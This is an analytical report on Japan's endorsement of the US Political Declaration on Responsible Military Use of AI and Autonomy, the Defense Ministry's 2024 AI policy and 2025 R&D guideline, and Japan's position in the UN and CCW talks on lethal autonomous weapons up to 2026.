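# Japan's endorsement of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, and what followed

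## What Japan endorsed in November 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement, drafted by the United States, with ten measures for governments to follow when their armed forces develop or use AI. Japan was among the first states to endorse it. On 1 November 2023 US Vice President Kamala Harris, visiting Britain for the AI Safety Summit, announced that 31 states had joined the United States. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists Japan among them. An event at UN headquarters in New York on 13 November launched the declaration's implementation. By that day the number had risen to 45, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), with South Korea and the Netherlands among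 the 14 newcomers. Japan's ambassador explained the country's decision in New York the same day.

Published totals of endorsing states differ, mostly because some include the United States and others don't. For 1 November, the White House gave 31, while *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gave 32. For 13 November, The Japan Times reported Japan and 44 other countries, 45 in total, while The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* included the United States in its count. The total also rose as more states joined. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 on 22 November, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, by the law firm Akin (2024), reported 54 by March 2024.

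Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has the final text on its website as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration defines artificial intelligence as a machine's ability to do work that would normally take human intelligence, such as spotting patterns or making predictions. Military AI is any such capability used by a defense establishment. Steene, who worked on the declaration at the Pentagon, and Jenks include payroll and promotion software in this definition, along with weapons and intelligence analysis. The declaration treats autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation.

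International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have never agreed on a definition. A May 2024 Japanese working paper, summarized in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ＬＡＷＳ分野における新興技術に係る我が国国連提出作業文書*, describes them similarly. States discuss LAWS in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led those talks since 2017. It works by consensus, so a few states can block a result.

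### The ten measures

The measures carry the letters A to J. In plain words:

- A. Armed forces adopt the declaration's principles and put them into practice. Endorsement by a foreign ministry is only the start; the defense ministry has to act on it.
- B. States take steps, such as legal reviews, so that their forces use AI in line with international law. Before fielding a drone that proposes targets, for instance, lawyers would ask whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer in the terrain where it will fly. States also consider how AI could protect civilians better, say by flagging a hospital close to a planned strike.
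- C. Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks give the example of a US directive that requires senior review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They also point out that this measure leaves out use, which falls under B, E and G.
- D. States try to minimize unintended bias. An army may deliberately build a preference for language skills into promotion software, to take a case from Steene and Jenks. It would not want the same software to mark down women because past promotion boards did.
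- E. The personnel involved exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using military AI.
- F. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are transparent to the state's own defense personnel, who can audit them. If a ship-recognition model takes a ferry for a warship, an engineer in the ministry should be able to trace the error back to the training images.
- G. People who use military AI, or approve its use, receive enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The danger is an officer who approves target after target in seconds because the software was right all week.
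- H. Each system has an explicit, well-defined use, and engineers design it for that use. Software for tracking aircraft over open sea does not become a tool for picking out drones above a city because a unit finds it handy.
- I. States test systems rigorously throughout their life. Where a system goes on learning in service, they monitor it: an underwater mine-hunter that updates its model after every patrol must still stop when it loses contact with its operators.
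- J. States build in safeguards against failure, including ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. The safeguard may itself be automatic. Steene and Jenks cite the self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human controller could.

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend the word in the case of testing because it allows tests to be more rigorous where failure would be more serious, so payroll software need not be tested as strictly as a missile. But it also lets each government judge for itself how much is enough. No measure prohibits a weapon or requires a person to approve each attack. The closest the declaration comes to requiring human approval is a line in the introductory paragraph that places military AI "within a responsible human chain of command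 and control".

### Six pledges and no enforcement

The verb in the ten measures is "should". In the six pledges that follow them it is "will". Endorsing states will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other efforts toward responsible and lawful military AI;
- continue discussions among themselves;
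- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
- promote the measures to the rest of the world, without prejudice to talks in other forums.

The pledge to release information is the most useful line in the declaration for anyone outside a defense ministry, because outsiders could check a published guideline, a named review body or an account of how testing works. Measure F provides transparency only to the ministry's own staff, and outsiders can't see whether an army trains its operators against automation bias. A long silence would also be a failure to keep the pledge, though a state could dispute this, because the text has no deadline or reporting format and each state decides what information is "appropriate".

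The declaration is non-binding, so it neither changes existing legal obligations nor adds new ones, as Steene and Jenks stress. It bans no weapons and creates no inspectors or penalties. IHL binds Japan as before. If the Ministry of Defense fielded a targeting model that nobody could audit, it would break a political promise, but not the law unless it also violated a rule that already applied.

### What changed after February 2023

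The United States announced a first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Depp (2024) observed in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that no other state publicly signed on to that draft. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November.

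The February version, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* gives in full, had twelve practices. The November version rewords ten of them, moves the twelfth, on continuing discussions, into the pledges, and drops the one on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
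| Publication | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles; states pledge to release information on implementation |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase absent |
| Development records | Auditable | Transparent to defense personnel as well as auditable |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
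| Protection of civilians | Only through compliance with IHL | States also consider using AI to improve it |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to them | No mention |

Depp considers the deletion of the nuclear language far more important than the other edits. He says many signatories were reluctant to agree on limits for nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimize the weapons. Depp also describes the commitment to further discussion as abandoned, which is not quite right, since it is still among the pledges. The edits removed the reference to exports.

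The November wording is vaguer than February's about what a state must publish, but it concerns practice, which an outsider would want to know about. The February pledges, as summarized in MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*, included a public commitment but no release of information about implementation. A duty to publish principles is easy to verify, but a state can easily satisfy it with a page of generalities.

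### Japan's reasons

Ishikane Kimihiro, Japan's ambassador to the UN, said at the New York event that Japan "fully endorses" the declaration and would contribute to its implementation and to later talks on additional norms (Ishikane, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*).

Ishikane made three main points in the speech. He said AI should be "human-centric", meaning that it should raise human capabilities "without controlling or dominating us". He said states should manage risk across the whole life cycle of a weapon system and train the people who use or oversee AI, which overlaps heavily with measures G, I and J. He also said governments should involve others, especially developers and innovators. This last point has no counterpart in the ten measures, which concern only states and their personnel.

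Ishikane set a fairly demanding standard for transparency, one that was Japan's own and went further than the declaration's pledge of "appropriate information". The ambassador called transparency an important confidence-building measure, meaning a step by which states reduce mutual suspicion by showing one another what they are doing, and described more disclosure of AI strategies, policies and military applications as "critically important".

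Ishikane also addressed nuclear weapons, which the final text does not mention. He welcomed the commitment of the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of them and encouraged the other nuclear-armed states to declare the same commitment. He said the declaration "complements and reinforces" the GGE's work on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

The Foreign Ministry gave a shorter explanation in Tokyo the next day. The Japan Times reported that the ministry shared Washington's aim of reducing the risks and uncertainties of military AI and welcomed efforts to strengthen compliance with international humanitarian law. The ministry had followed the initiative since February.

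All of this was consistent with Japan's earlier statements. At a CCW meeting in April 2016, Japan said it had "no plan to develop robots with humans out of the loop" that might kill indiscriminately. Its officials told the GGE in August 2018 that Japan would not develop LAWS and that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", according to The Diplomat (2019). The Associated Press (2019) reported that Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa repeated in Geneva in March 2019 that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so.

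The fullest statement of that position is a working paper from the same month, the Government of Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Japan ruled out only lethal weapons that are fully autonomous. It said it intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons with meaningful human control, which it argued could save labor, strike more accurately and reduce human error. It wanted any international rules to cover only lethal, fully autonomous systems without such control, and said research should not be restricted merely because the results might be used in weapons. Japan considered a binding treaty desirable in principle but too difficult to conclude immediately. In the meantime, it favored an agreed outcome document and offered to work with France and Germany, which had proposed a political declaration on LAWS.

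The format of the 2023 declaration suited Japan well, but its content was a weaker fit. The declaration does not include the phrase "meaningful human control", which Japan in 2019 called "indispensable" for lethal weapons. Even the weaker "appropriate levels of human judgment" had been removed from the text by November. Endorsement did not cancel Japan's earlier statements, but another endorsing state could build the weapons Japan has renounced without contradicting any of the ten measures, provided it tested and reviewed them and kept a way to switch them off.

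### The dispute over voluntary rules

Campaigners for a treaty attacked the declaration from the day of its launch. Their main charge is that it substitutes voluntary principles for binding ones. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law, quotes a Stop Killer Robots official who called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work toward a treaty on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare argued in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that a state can endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then violate them with impunity.

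Supporters answer that a treaty on LAWS would not cover most military AI. Kahn (2024) argues in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that the declaration covers everything from logistics to targeting. Kahn also argues that such confidence-building measures worked during the Cold War because they accumulated, each dealing with one source of misunderstanding. In a press report excerpted in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Kahn adds that the declaration could open a practical path to a binding agreement. A Lawfare article argues that a government is less likely to treat safety as an afterthought if it commits itself publicly before it builds its AI weapons.

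Klare is right about enforcement, and Kahn does not claim otherwise. The charge that the declaration displaced work toward a treaty is harder to support with the evidence from 2023. A clear majority of states already favored a binding instrument, and the GGE's consensus rule had held them back for years before the United States drafted the declaration. The United States opposed a treaty with or without the declaration. But the declaration did give reluctant governments a respectable alternative to point to, and its clause about not prejudicing other talks does little to stop them from using it that way.

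Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that China did not join. Russia and North Korea did not join either. Depp warns that talks among governments that already agree only write down an existing norm. This seriously limits the declaration's value to Japan, because the neighbors whose military AI worries it most have promised nothing under it.

Japan had not been among the states seeking a new treaty on autonomous weapons before it endorsed the declaration. In May 2023, it joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles to the GGE that restated what existing IHL requires of autonomous weapons. The GGE did not adopt them.

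## The Ministry of Defense turns principles into rules, July 2024 to June 2025

Japan's endorsement had little practical effect until its Ministry of Defense acted on it. On 2 July 2024 the ministry published its first general policy on AI, the Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI (the 2024 Basic Policy). The policy is mainly about increasing the use of AI in the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. In June 2025 the ministry added a guideline for the research and development of equipment (the 2025 Guideline), which contains most of the rules.

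### The 2024 Basic Policy

The ministry gives two main reasons for wanting AI. Japan's population is shrinking and aging, so the Self-Defense Forces have to use their people more efficiently. Warfare is also changing, and the ministry regards Japan's ability to handle new ways of fighting as a major test of its defenses. It cites ASTARTE, a US program that would apply AI to command and control by combining data from many systems, and China's reported use of AI to strengthen its unmanned forces.

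The policy has three parts, which the ministry's summary slides label "Ends", "Ways" and "Means". Part 1 covers the background and purpose, Part 2 the uses of AI and its risks, and Part 3 the work needed on data, staff, research and international cooperation. The ministry also wanted to explain its thinking to the public, foreign partners and companies that might work with it.

According to Part 2, AI suits a task if people have already identified the problem, the problem has a correct answer, one of AI's functions (such as classification or anomaly detection) can solve it, and there is enough good data to learn from. The ministry warns that accuracy drops when real conditions differ from the training data and that AI copes poorly with unprecedented situations. It admits that it has far less military data than civilian developers have for their own uses, and it suggests holding exercises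 solely to collect more.

The policy names seven priority fields, though it encourages staff to try AI elsewhere too:

- detecting and identifying targets in radar tracks, satellite images and aerial photographs;
- collecting and analyzing intelligence, including social media and radio signals;
- command and control, including better targeting and proposed courses of action for commanders;
- logistics, such as forecasting demand for spare parts;
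- unmanned systems, including their decisions about how to act;
- cybersecurity;
- office work.

For all of these, the ministry requires that AI support human judgment and that users ensure human involvement. It takes the idea from two civilian documents, the government's 2019 principles for a human-centered AI society and the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. It reproduces long passages from the business guidelines but notes that not everything in them fits defense.

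The rule doesn't specify who must be involved, at what point or how closely. An officer counts as involved whether they glance at a ranked list of targets or examine and approve each strike. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the fifth field, where software would decide how an unmanned vehicle behaves.

Kojima (小島, 2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, a column for the technology site ASCII, calls the 2024 policy "somewhat restrained" compared with the Defense AI Vision that replaced it in November 2026. That fairly describes the policy's tone, but its list of fields already included targeting.

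### What the policy promised about the declaration

The Basic Policy mentions the Political Declaration in two sections of Part 3. Section 4, on research and development, restates Japan's stance against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mentions its endorsement of the declaration. The ministry promises to work out how to put this "series of commitments" into practice in this work, and to write its own guideline for doing so.

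In Section 7, on arms control and ethics, the ministry says it will confirm that AI equipment complies with the law, in particular IHL, both when developing and when introducing it. The ministry promises only to keep studying what measures to take for responsible use across the equipment's whole life cycle, including operation. It also plans to learn from other countries' practice through the declaration's meetings and a US-led partnership on defense AI.

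In July 2024 the ministry committed to a guideline for developers and put off guidance for the people who would operate the systems, although the declaration covers both groups.

### How the 2025 Guideline works

The Ministry of Defense produced the promised document, the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, in eleven months. It reprints the ten measures in full as a table, and its stated purpose is to put Japan's commitments into concrete form. It is also meant to reduce uncertainty for companies taking part in defense research by setting out the rules in advance, which the ministry hopes will bring more AI into equipment.

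The guideline covers projects from the concept stage to the end of research and development. The Japanese text limits it "in principle" to projects that build prototypes. Each project goes through up to three steps.

The Ministry of Defense first sorts equipment by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability within the system. If it does not, the equipment is low-risk, and the office running the project checks it against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings, with no outside review. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), the ministry's English summary, describes this risk management as "basic", while the Japanese original, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), uses a word closer to "slight".

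**Legal and policy review.** Everything else goes to this review before the project begins. The project office has to defend its concept before a body that takes overall decisions on AI equipment, and the reviewers must include legal experts. They apply two requirements:

- A-1 concerns legality. Reviewers ask whether the concept lets the equipment distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid excessive civilian harm, allow precautions before and during an attack, and avoid unnecessary suffering.
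- A-2 rules out lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Reviewers ask whether the concept leaves room for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and keeps the weapon within a responsible human chain of command.

If the concept fails, the ministry cancels the project. If it passes, the equipment becomes high-risk and moves on to the technical review.

The ministry based both requirements on its May 2024 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The ministry treats A-1 as a restatement of existing law and A-2 as Japan's current policy, which it may revise if international discussions produce a view it prefers. For now, A-2 is stricter than the declaration, whose final text omits a similar phrase about human judgment from an earlier version. In Japan, the phrase is part of a test, and failing that test can end a project.

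**Technical review.** A panel of the ministry's own AI specialists examines the prototype, with advice from outside experts if it needs it. The review takes place at several milestones: before the project starts, before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before operation. The panel checks seven requirements:

- B-1: the roles and responsibilities of operator and machine are clear, and the operator can intervene and control the system.
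- B-2: operators can learn how the system behaves, and its design discourages them from relying on it too much.
- B-3: developers have looked for harmful bias in data and models and reduced it.
- B-4: records of data, algorithms and design allow a later check, and a named person is accountable.
- B-5: varied tests show that the system is reliable, effective and secure, using data that resemble real operations.
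- B-6: a safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunction or serious failure.
- B-7: the design allows operation within international and domestic law.

An appendix shows how a project office might check these requirements using 14 tools from the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit. One tool for B-2 is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. Another detects "drift", the growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. A third, for B-5, attacks the model with deliberately misleading inputs and measures how often the attacks succeed.

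The appendix is useful for engineering, but it has no tool for B-1 or B-7, the requirements on human responsibility and law. Its fairness tools are also poorly suited to military systems, because they come from civilian software and check for discrimination by attributes such as race and sex. A developer of a ship-recognition model would care more about whether the training images include enough fishing boats.

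### An illustration: attack drones that coordinate

The ministry's August 2025 project evaluations describe a study that is a good test of the process. The classification below is illustrative and is not the ministry's own.

The study aims to let one person control several small attack drones at once. The drones would search for boats and light armored vehicles around Japan's islands, pick out targets and attack them together or at intervals. The ministry planned to spend about 2.5 billion yen on prototypes between fiscal 2026 and 2028 and to test them in fiscal 2028 and 2029. The evaluation doesn't specify whether the software uses machine learning, but this report assumes that it does.

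The software is easy to classify because it helps choose targets and coordinates the attack. Its output affects a destructive function, so the project goes to legal and policy review.

Under A-1, the reviewers would ask how the drones tell a landing craft from a fishing boat, and whether the operator can call off an attack if a ferry comes into view. A-2 is harder to apply. The concept should pass if the operator looks at each boat the software has picked out and confirms the attack. If the operator only marks out a stretch of sea and the drones choose among the boats in it, the drones still don't operate completely without human involvement, because a person launched them and set the limits. But the reviewers would have to decide whether that is an appropriate level of human judgment, and the guideline sets no threshold.

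If the project passed, the technical panel would review it before work began and again during the work. Before approving the design, the panel might ask what the drones do when they lose contact with one another (B-6) and whether the screen design leads the operator to accept every suggestion (B-2). Before the tests, it would want data from rough seas, poor light and clear days (B-5). The last check, before operation, is especially important here because the ministry plans to give the drones to units early and evaluate them in the field.

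A model that predicts when the same drones need new batteries would be low-risk. The project office would check it on its own.

### The ten measures and the Japanese rules

The table compares the ten measures with the 2024 Basic Policy ("policy") and the 2025 Guideline (requirements A-1 to B-7). The matching is an interpretation, since the guideline reprints the measures but doesn't pair each with its own requirements.

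| Measure | Japanese answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt the principles | Both documents | Detailed rules only for research and development |
| B. Legal review; protect civilians | A-1, B-7; policy promises legal checks on introduction | No procedure for finished products; no specific plan to protect civilians better with AI |
| C. Senior oversight | Legal and policy review | Seniority of reviewers unspecified; deployment not covered |
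| D. Reduce bias | B-3 | Self-check only for low-risk systems |
| E. Appropriate care | B-1 | Concerns design, not conduct in operations |
| F. Transparent, auditable methods | B-4 | Finished products not covered |
| G. Training | B-2; AI courses in the policy | No required training for those who use a system or approve its use |
| H. Well-defined uses | Reviewers examine the planned use; B-1 defines roles | No new review if the use changes later |
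| I. Lifelong testing | B-5; review milestones | No procedure for retesting after units take over |
| J. Safeguards | B-6; operator control under B-1 | No explicit requirement for an off switch |

Japan has addressed every measure in some way. Its responses are strongest on bias, records and testing during development, where engineers have specific questions to answer, and weakest on what happens once a unit has the equipment. The guideline recommends that future operators take part in design and trials. Once the developers have sufficiently verified the system, they hand over risk management to the units, but the guideline has no rules for the units after that.

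Training is a partial exception. The ministry already ran basic, intermediate and practical AI courses in 2024, and the policy recommends basic knowledge of AI for everyone from operational planners to maintenance crews. Its example of the minimum a user should know is that AI can produce false information, so a person must make the final decision. That is sensible, but under measure G people should also know the limits of the particular system they use or approve.

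### What falls outside the guideline

The guideline's restriction to research and development matters more as Japan buys more ready-made AI. In its August 2026 budget request, the ministry planned a decision-support system to help the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that directs all three services, select targets and see the current situation. The ministry wanted to build it quickly with existing foreign technology. The guideline was not written for such a purchase. The legal check that the 2024 policy promises when AI is introduced would still apply, but no published requirements for purchased systems correspond to B-1 to B-7.

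Even if Japan developed such a system itself, it might count as low-risk. If the software only ranks targets on a screen and an officer gives orders through a separate system, a project office could argue that the AI has no effect on a destructive function "within the system". A cautious reviewer could answer that the AI obviously affects what gets destroyed. The guideline's wording allows both readings, and the narrower one would let the project office check its own targeting software. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the sorting step, because automation bias is a particular danger in this kind of tool.

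The definition of AI also limits the guideline's scope. Both documents define AI as machine learning, because learned systems bring problems, such as biased data, that older software did not. The declaration defines it more broadly. A drone that used hand-written rules to attack any radar matching a fixed list of signals could be highly autonomous and still fall outside the guideline and its review process. IHL and Japan's stance against fully autonomous lethal weapons would still apply to it.

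A-2 will be difficult to apply to systems that can lose contact with their operators. The ministry wants a drone to accompany Japan's next fighter aircraft from about 2035. In an August 2026 call for proposals, it asked for technology that would let the drone assess its surroundings, decide and act when instructions stop arriving, and explain its reasons to the pilot. It is unclear from the call whether the drone could use lethal force while cut off. If it could, reviewers would have to decide whether a pilot's earlier instructions are enough human involvement for an attack the pilot can no longer stop.

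The ministry also left itself a good deal of flexibility. It handles projects already under way in June 2025 case by case, depending on their progress. At least three of the four AI research projects in its summary began before then, including one on a combat-support unmanned surface vessel that runs from fiscal 2024 to 2030. The ministry expects to update the guideline, which is a "living document", and sets out the details of review procedures and institutions separately. Outsiders can't tell from the guideline alone how senior the reviewers are, how they settle disagreements or whether they publish anything.

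### Outside scrutiny and signs of use

Outside experts examined the ministry's AI promotion program, though not the guideline, at a public spending review on 20 June 2025. The program cost about 120 million yen and provided advice and training for AI projects worth 90.6 billion yen in fiscal 2023, 85 billion in 2024 and 54.7 billion in 2025.

Experts pushed for better evidence of results and for speed more than for tighter safeguards. Several objected that the ministry measured success by the number of AI projects and pieces of advice, and one pointed out that projects of little use would also raise the count. The official in charge agreed that the ministry was still working out its indicators by trial and error. Other experts urged the ministry to move faster, citing Ukraine, and one warned that civilian AI rules might hamper defense.

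The ministry's project papers from that summer show little sign of the guideline's reviews. The August 2025 evaluations cover three new studies of unmanned systems: the attack drones, the fighter's companion drone, and ground vehicles that would carry supplies, scout and support attacks. None of the three evaluations mentions a risk class, a legal and policy review or a technical review. Each records that outside experts did not object to the need for the project.

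This is weak evidence that no reviews took place. The evaluations cover need, efficiency, effectiveness and cost, and the studies were due to start only in fiscal 2026, so the reviews could have come later. The ministry could remove the doubt by adding each project's risk class and review dates to these papers. That would reveal very little about the weapon.

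## Japan in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

The Ministry of Defense based the legal and policy tests in its 2025 Guideline on a position Japan had already presented to the UN. Since 2024 Japan has argued that no country should develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It has also argued that it is more important for rules on autonomous weapons to include the major military powers than to be legally binding. In November 2026 most states at a conference in Geneva wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but two of those powers, the United States and Russia, obstructed the effort.

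### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW is a framework to which states add separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that join it. The usual precedent for LAWS is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it. By May 2026 the laser protocol had 111 members and the convention had 128, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

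The parties to the convention decide by consensus, as the GGE does, so one government can block a decision the other 127 support. The rule also applies to procedure, so a single objection can delay even a meeting's agenda.

The GGE meets for ten days a year. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was to prepare the contents of a text while leaving open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker.

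The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it can pass a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems over the objections of any power. It can't add a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### The working paper of May 2024

In December 2023 the General Assembly asked governments for their views on LAWS. Japan (2024) replied on 24 May with an eight-page working paper, its most detailed statement on the subject since 2019. It covers lethal weapons that find, choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. Japan says that states should not permit the development or use of two kinds of weapon:

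- weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise impossible to use in accordance with IHL;
- autonomous weapons with lethal force that operate "completely without human involvement", do not involve "an appropriate level of human judgment" and cannot operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

The first item restates existing law. The second goes further, since Japan acknowledges that IHL doesn't explicitly mention human involvement. Japan gives three reasons for requiring it anyway. A weapon used without human involvement may not behave as its users intend and may harm civilians. Investigators may also struggle to identify the commander or operator responsible. Finally, IHL places its obligations on the parties to a conflict, not on machines.

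Commanders and operators must therefore know enough about the weapon to use it as they intend and be able to exercise appropriate judgment. Japan doesn't require a person to approve each target. For weapons outside the two prohibited kinds, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, for example through self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. A drone might be allowed to attack warships in a marked zone for two hours and then have to disarm.

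Japan wants to keep this large middle category because it sees military benefits in it. It argues that weapons with some autonomy and assured human involvement can reduce human error, improve compliance with IHL and save labor. Japan's statement that it "does not intend to develop" autonomous weapons applies only to lethal ones that operate completely without human involvement.

The paper also contains promises about Japan's own forces. Japan says it will train commanders and operators who use AI, as well as those who instruct them to use it. This is close to measure G of the Political Declaration and goes beyond the 2025 Guideline, which requires no such training.

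Japan wrote that the outcome of the talks needs "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", and suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations. It also wanted to keep talks on LAWS separate from talks on responsible military AI, because armed forces lawfully use AI for many other purposes, such as decision support. Under that division, software that recommends targets to an officer would fall outside any LAWS prohibition, and only voluntary commitments like the Political Declaration would address it specifically.

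### Open questions in the wording

An officer might set a sentry gun to fire overnight at anyone who lands on a closed beach. The gun would then find and shoot people by itself, so it would fit Japan's description of the weapons under discussion. But it wouldn't operate completely without human involvement, because the officer chose the place, the hours and the kind of target.

Whether Japan would prohibit the gun depends partly on how one reads the second item. If a weapon must meet all three conditions to be prohibited, the officer's small part is enough to keep the gun permitted, however poor the judgment involved. If the last two conditions only explain what "completely without human involvement" means, reviewers have to ask whether the officer's judgment was "appropriate". Japan sets no threshold for that. It says that what counts as "meaningful" involvement may vary with the weapon,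 the situation and future technology.

This is looser than Japan's language in 2019, when it called "meaningful human control" indispensable for lethal weapons. By 2024 Japan treated "control", "judgment" and "supervision" as terms with several meanings, and it chose "judgment" for its own test.

Japan's renunciation of fully autonomous lethal weapons could also change. Japan says that these weapons have not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance with IHL "at least in the present moment". If it decided that they had, it would lose one of its main reasons for renouncing them, although its argument about accountability would remain.

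Arab News (2024) ran a Jiji Press report under the headline *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a broader claim than any in the paper. Foreign Minister Kamikawa Yoko said at the time that Japan would seek international understanding through discussions that considered both humanitarian and security concerns.

### From the working paper to September 2026

Japan had earlier been less definite about the form of the rules. In March 2024 its deputy disarmament representative in Geneva, Shigeru Umetsu, advised the GGE to concentrate on discussing substance. If those discussions went well, he argued in *General statement* (2024), states would "naturally see what the form of the outcome should be". The May paper then played down legal force. In June Umetsu (2024) welcomed the Political Declaration in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, and said that consensus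 within the CCW was "the best way to ensure the effectiveness of the rules". In August, in a second *General statement* (2024), he backed the draft elements circulated by the GGE's Dutch chair, calling them a "meaningful foundation".

Much of the detail in Japan's position comes from joint work with the United States and the other partners behind the 2023 draft articles. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Japan has submitted joint papers since 2022. The 2024 paper repeatedly refers to the draft articles for specific measures, including those on precautions and accountability.

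In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to move toward negotiations based on the chair's draft text, Automated Decision Research reported. The CCW's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Japan's *Working paper* (2025) for the meeting promised to spare no effort in forming "effective rules" and fulfilling the GGE's existing mandate, but did not ask for negotiations.

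The GGE agreed on its elements on 4 September 2026. As summarized by 日本時事新聞, they resemble Japan's 2024 paper in many respects. States should operate LAWS under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, and people remain responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. If that is right, three years of consensus talks did not produce the specific ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons that Japan says is needed.

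Japan's ambassador, Ichikawa Tomiko, nevertheless called the result "remarkable" at a preparatory meeting on 7 September. Ichikawa (2026) said it was essential to "continue substantive discussions" in the CCW with its "major players" and to work toward rules that could gain consensus.

Other delegations were more specific the next day, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. Austria said another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies. Britain and South Korea, like Japan, supported a new mandate without asking for negotiations. France said the mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with everyone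 to find a version that could win consensus. Japan could have said the same as France and still insisted on including the major powers.

### Votes in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) every autumn since 2023, and the requests in these resolutions have grown over time. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the committee vote. The G7 countries, including Japan and the United States, later voted for the resolution in the full Assembly, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

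The 2024 resolution added talks in New York open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it in the Assembly, according to a United Nations account of the vote. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee result, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the final result. The committee's resolution of 29 October 2026 urged CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. Five states opposed it, which 日本時事新聞 lists as the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus.

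| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | For |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Not against | Not against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Committee stage only | Not against | Against |

"Not against" means the country voted for the resolution, abstained or did not vote. No explanation of vote by Japan has been found for any of the four years.

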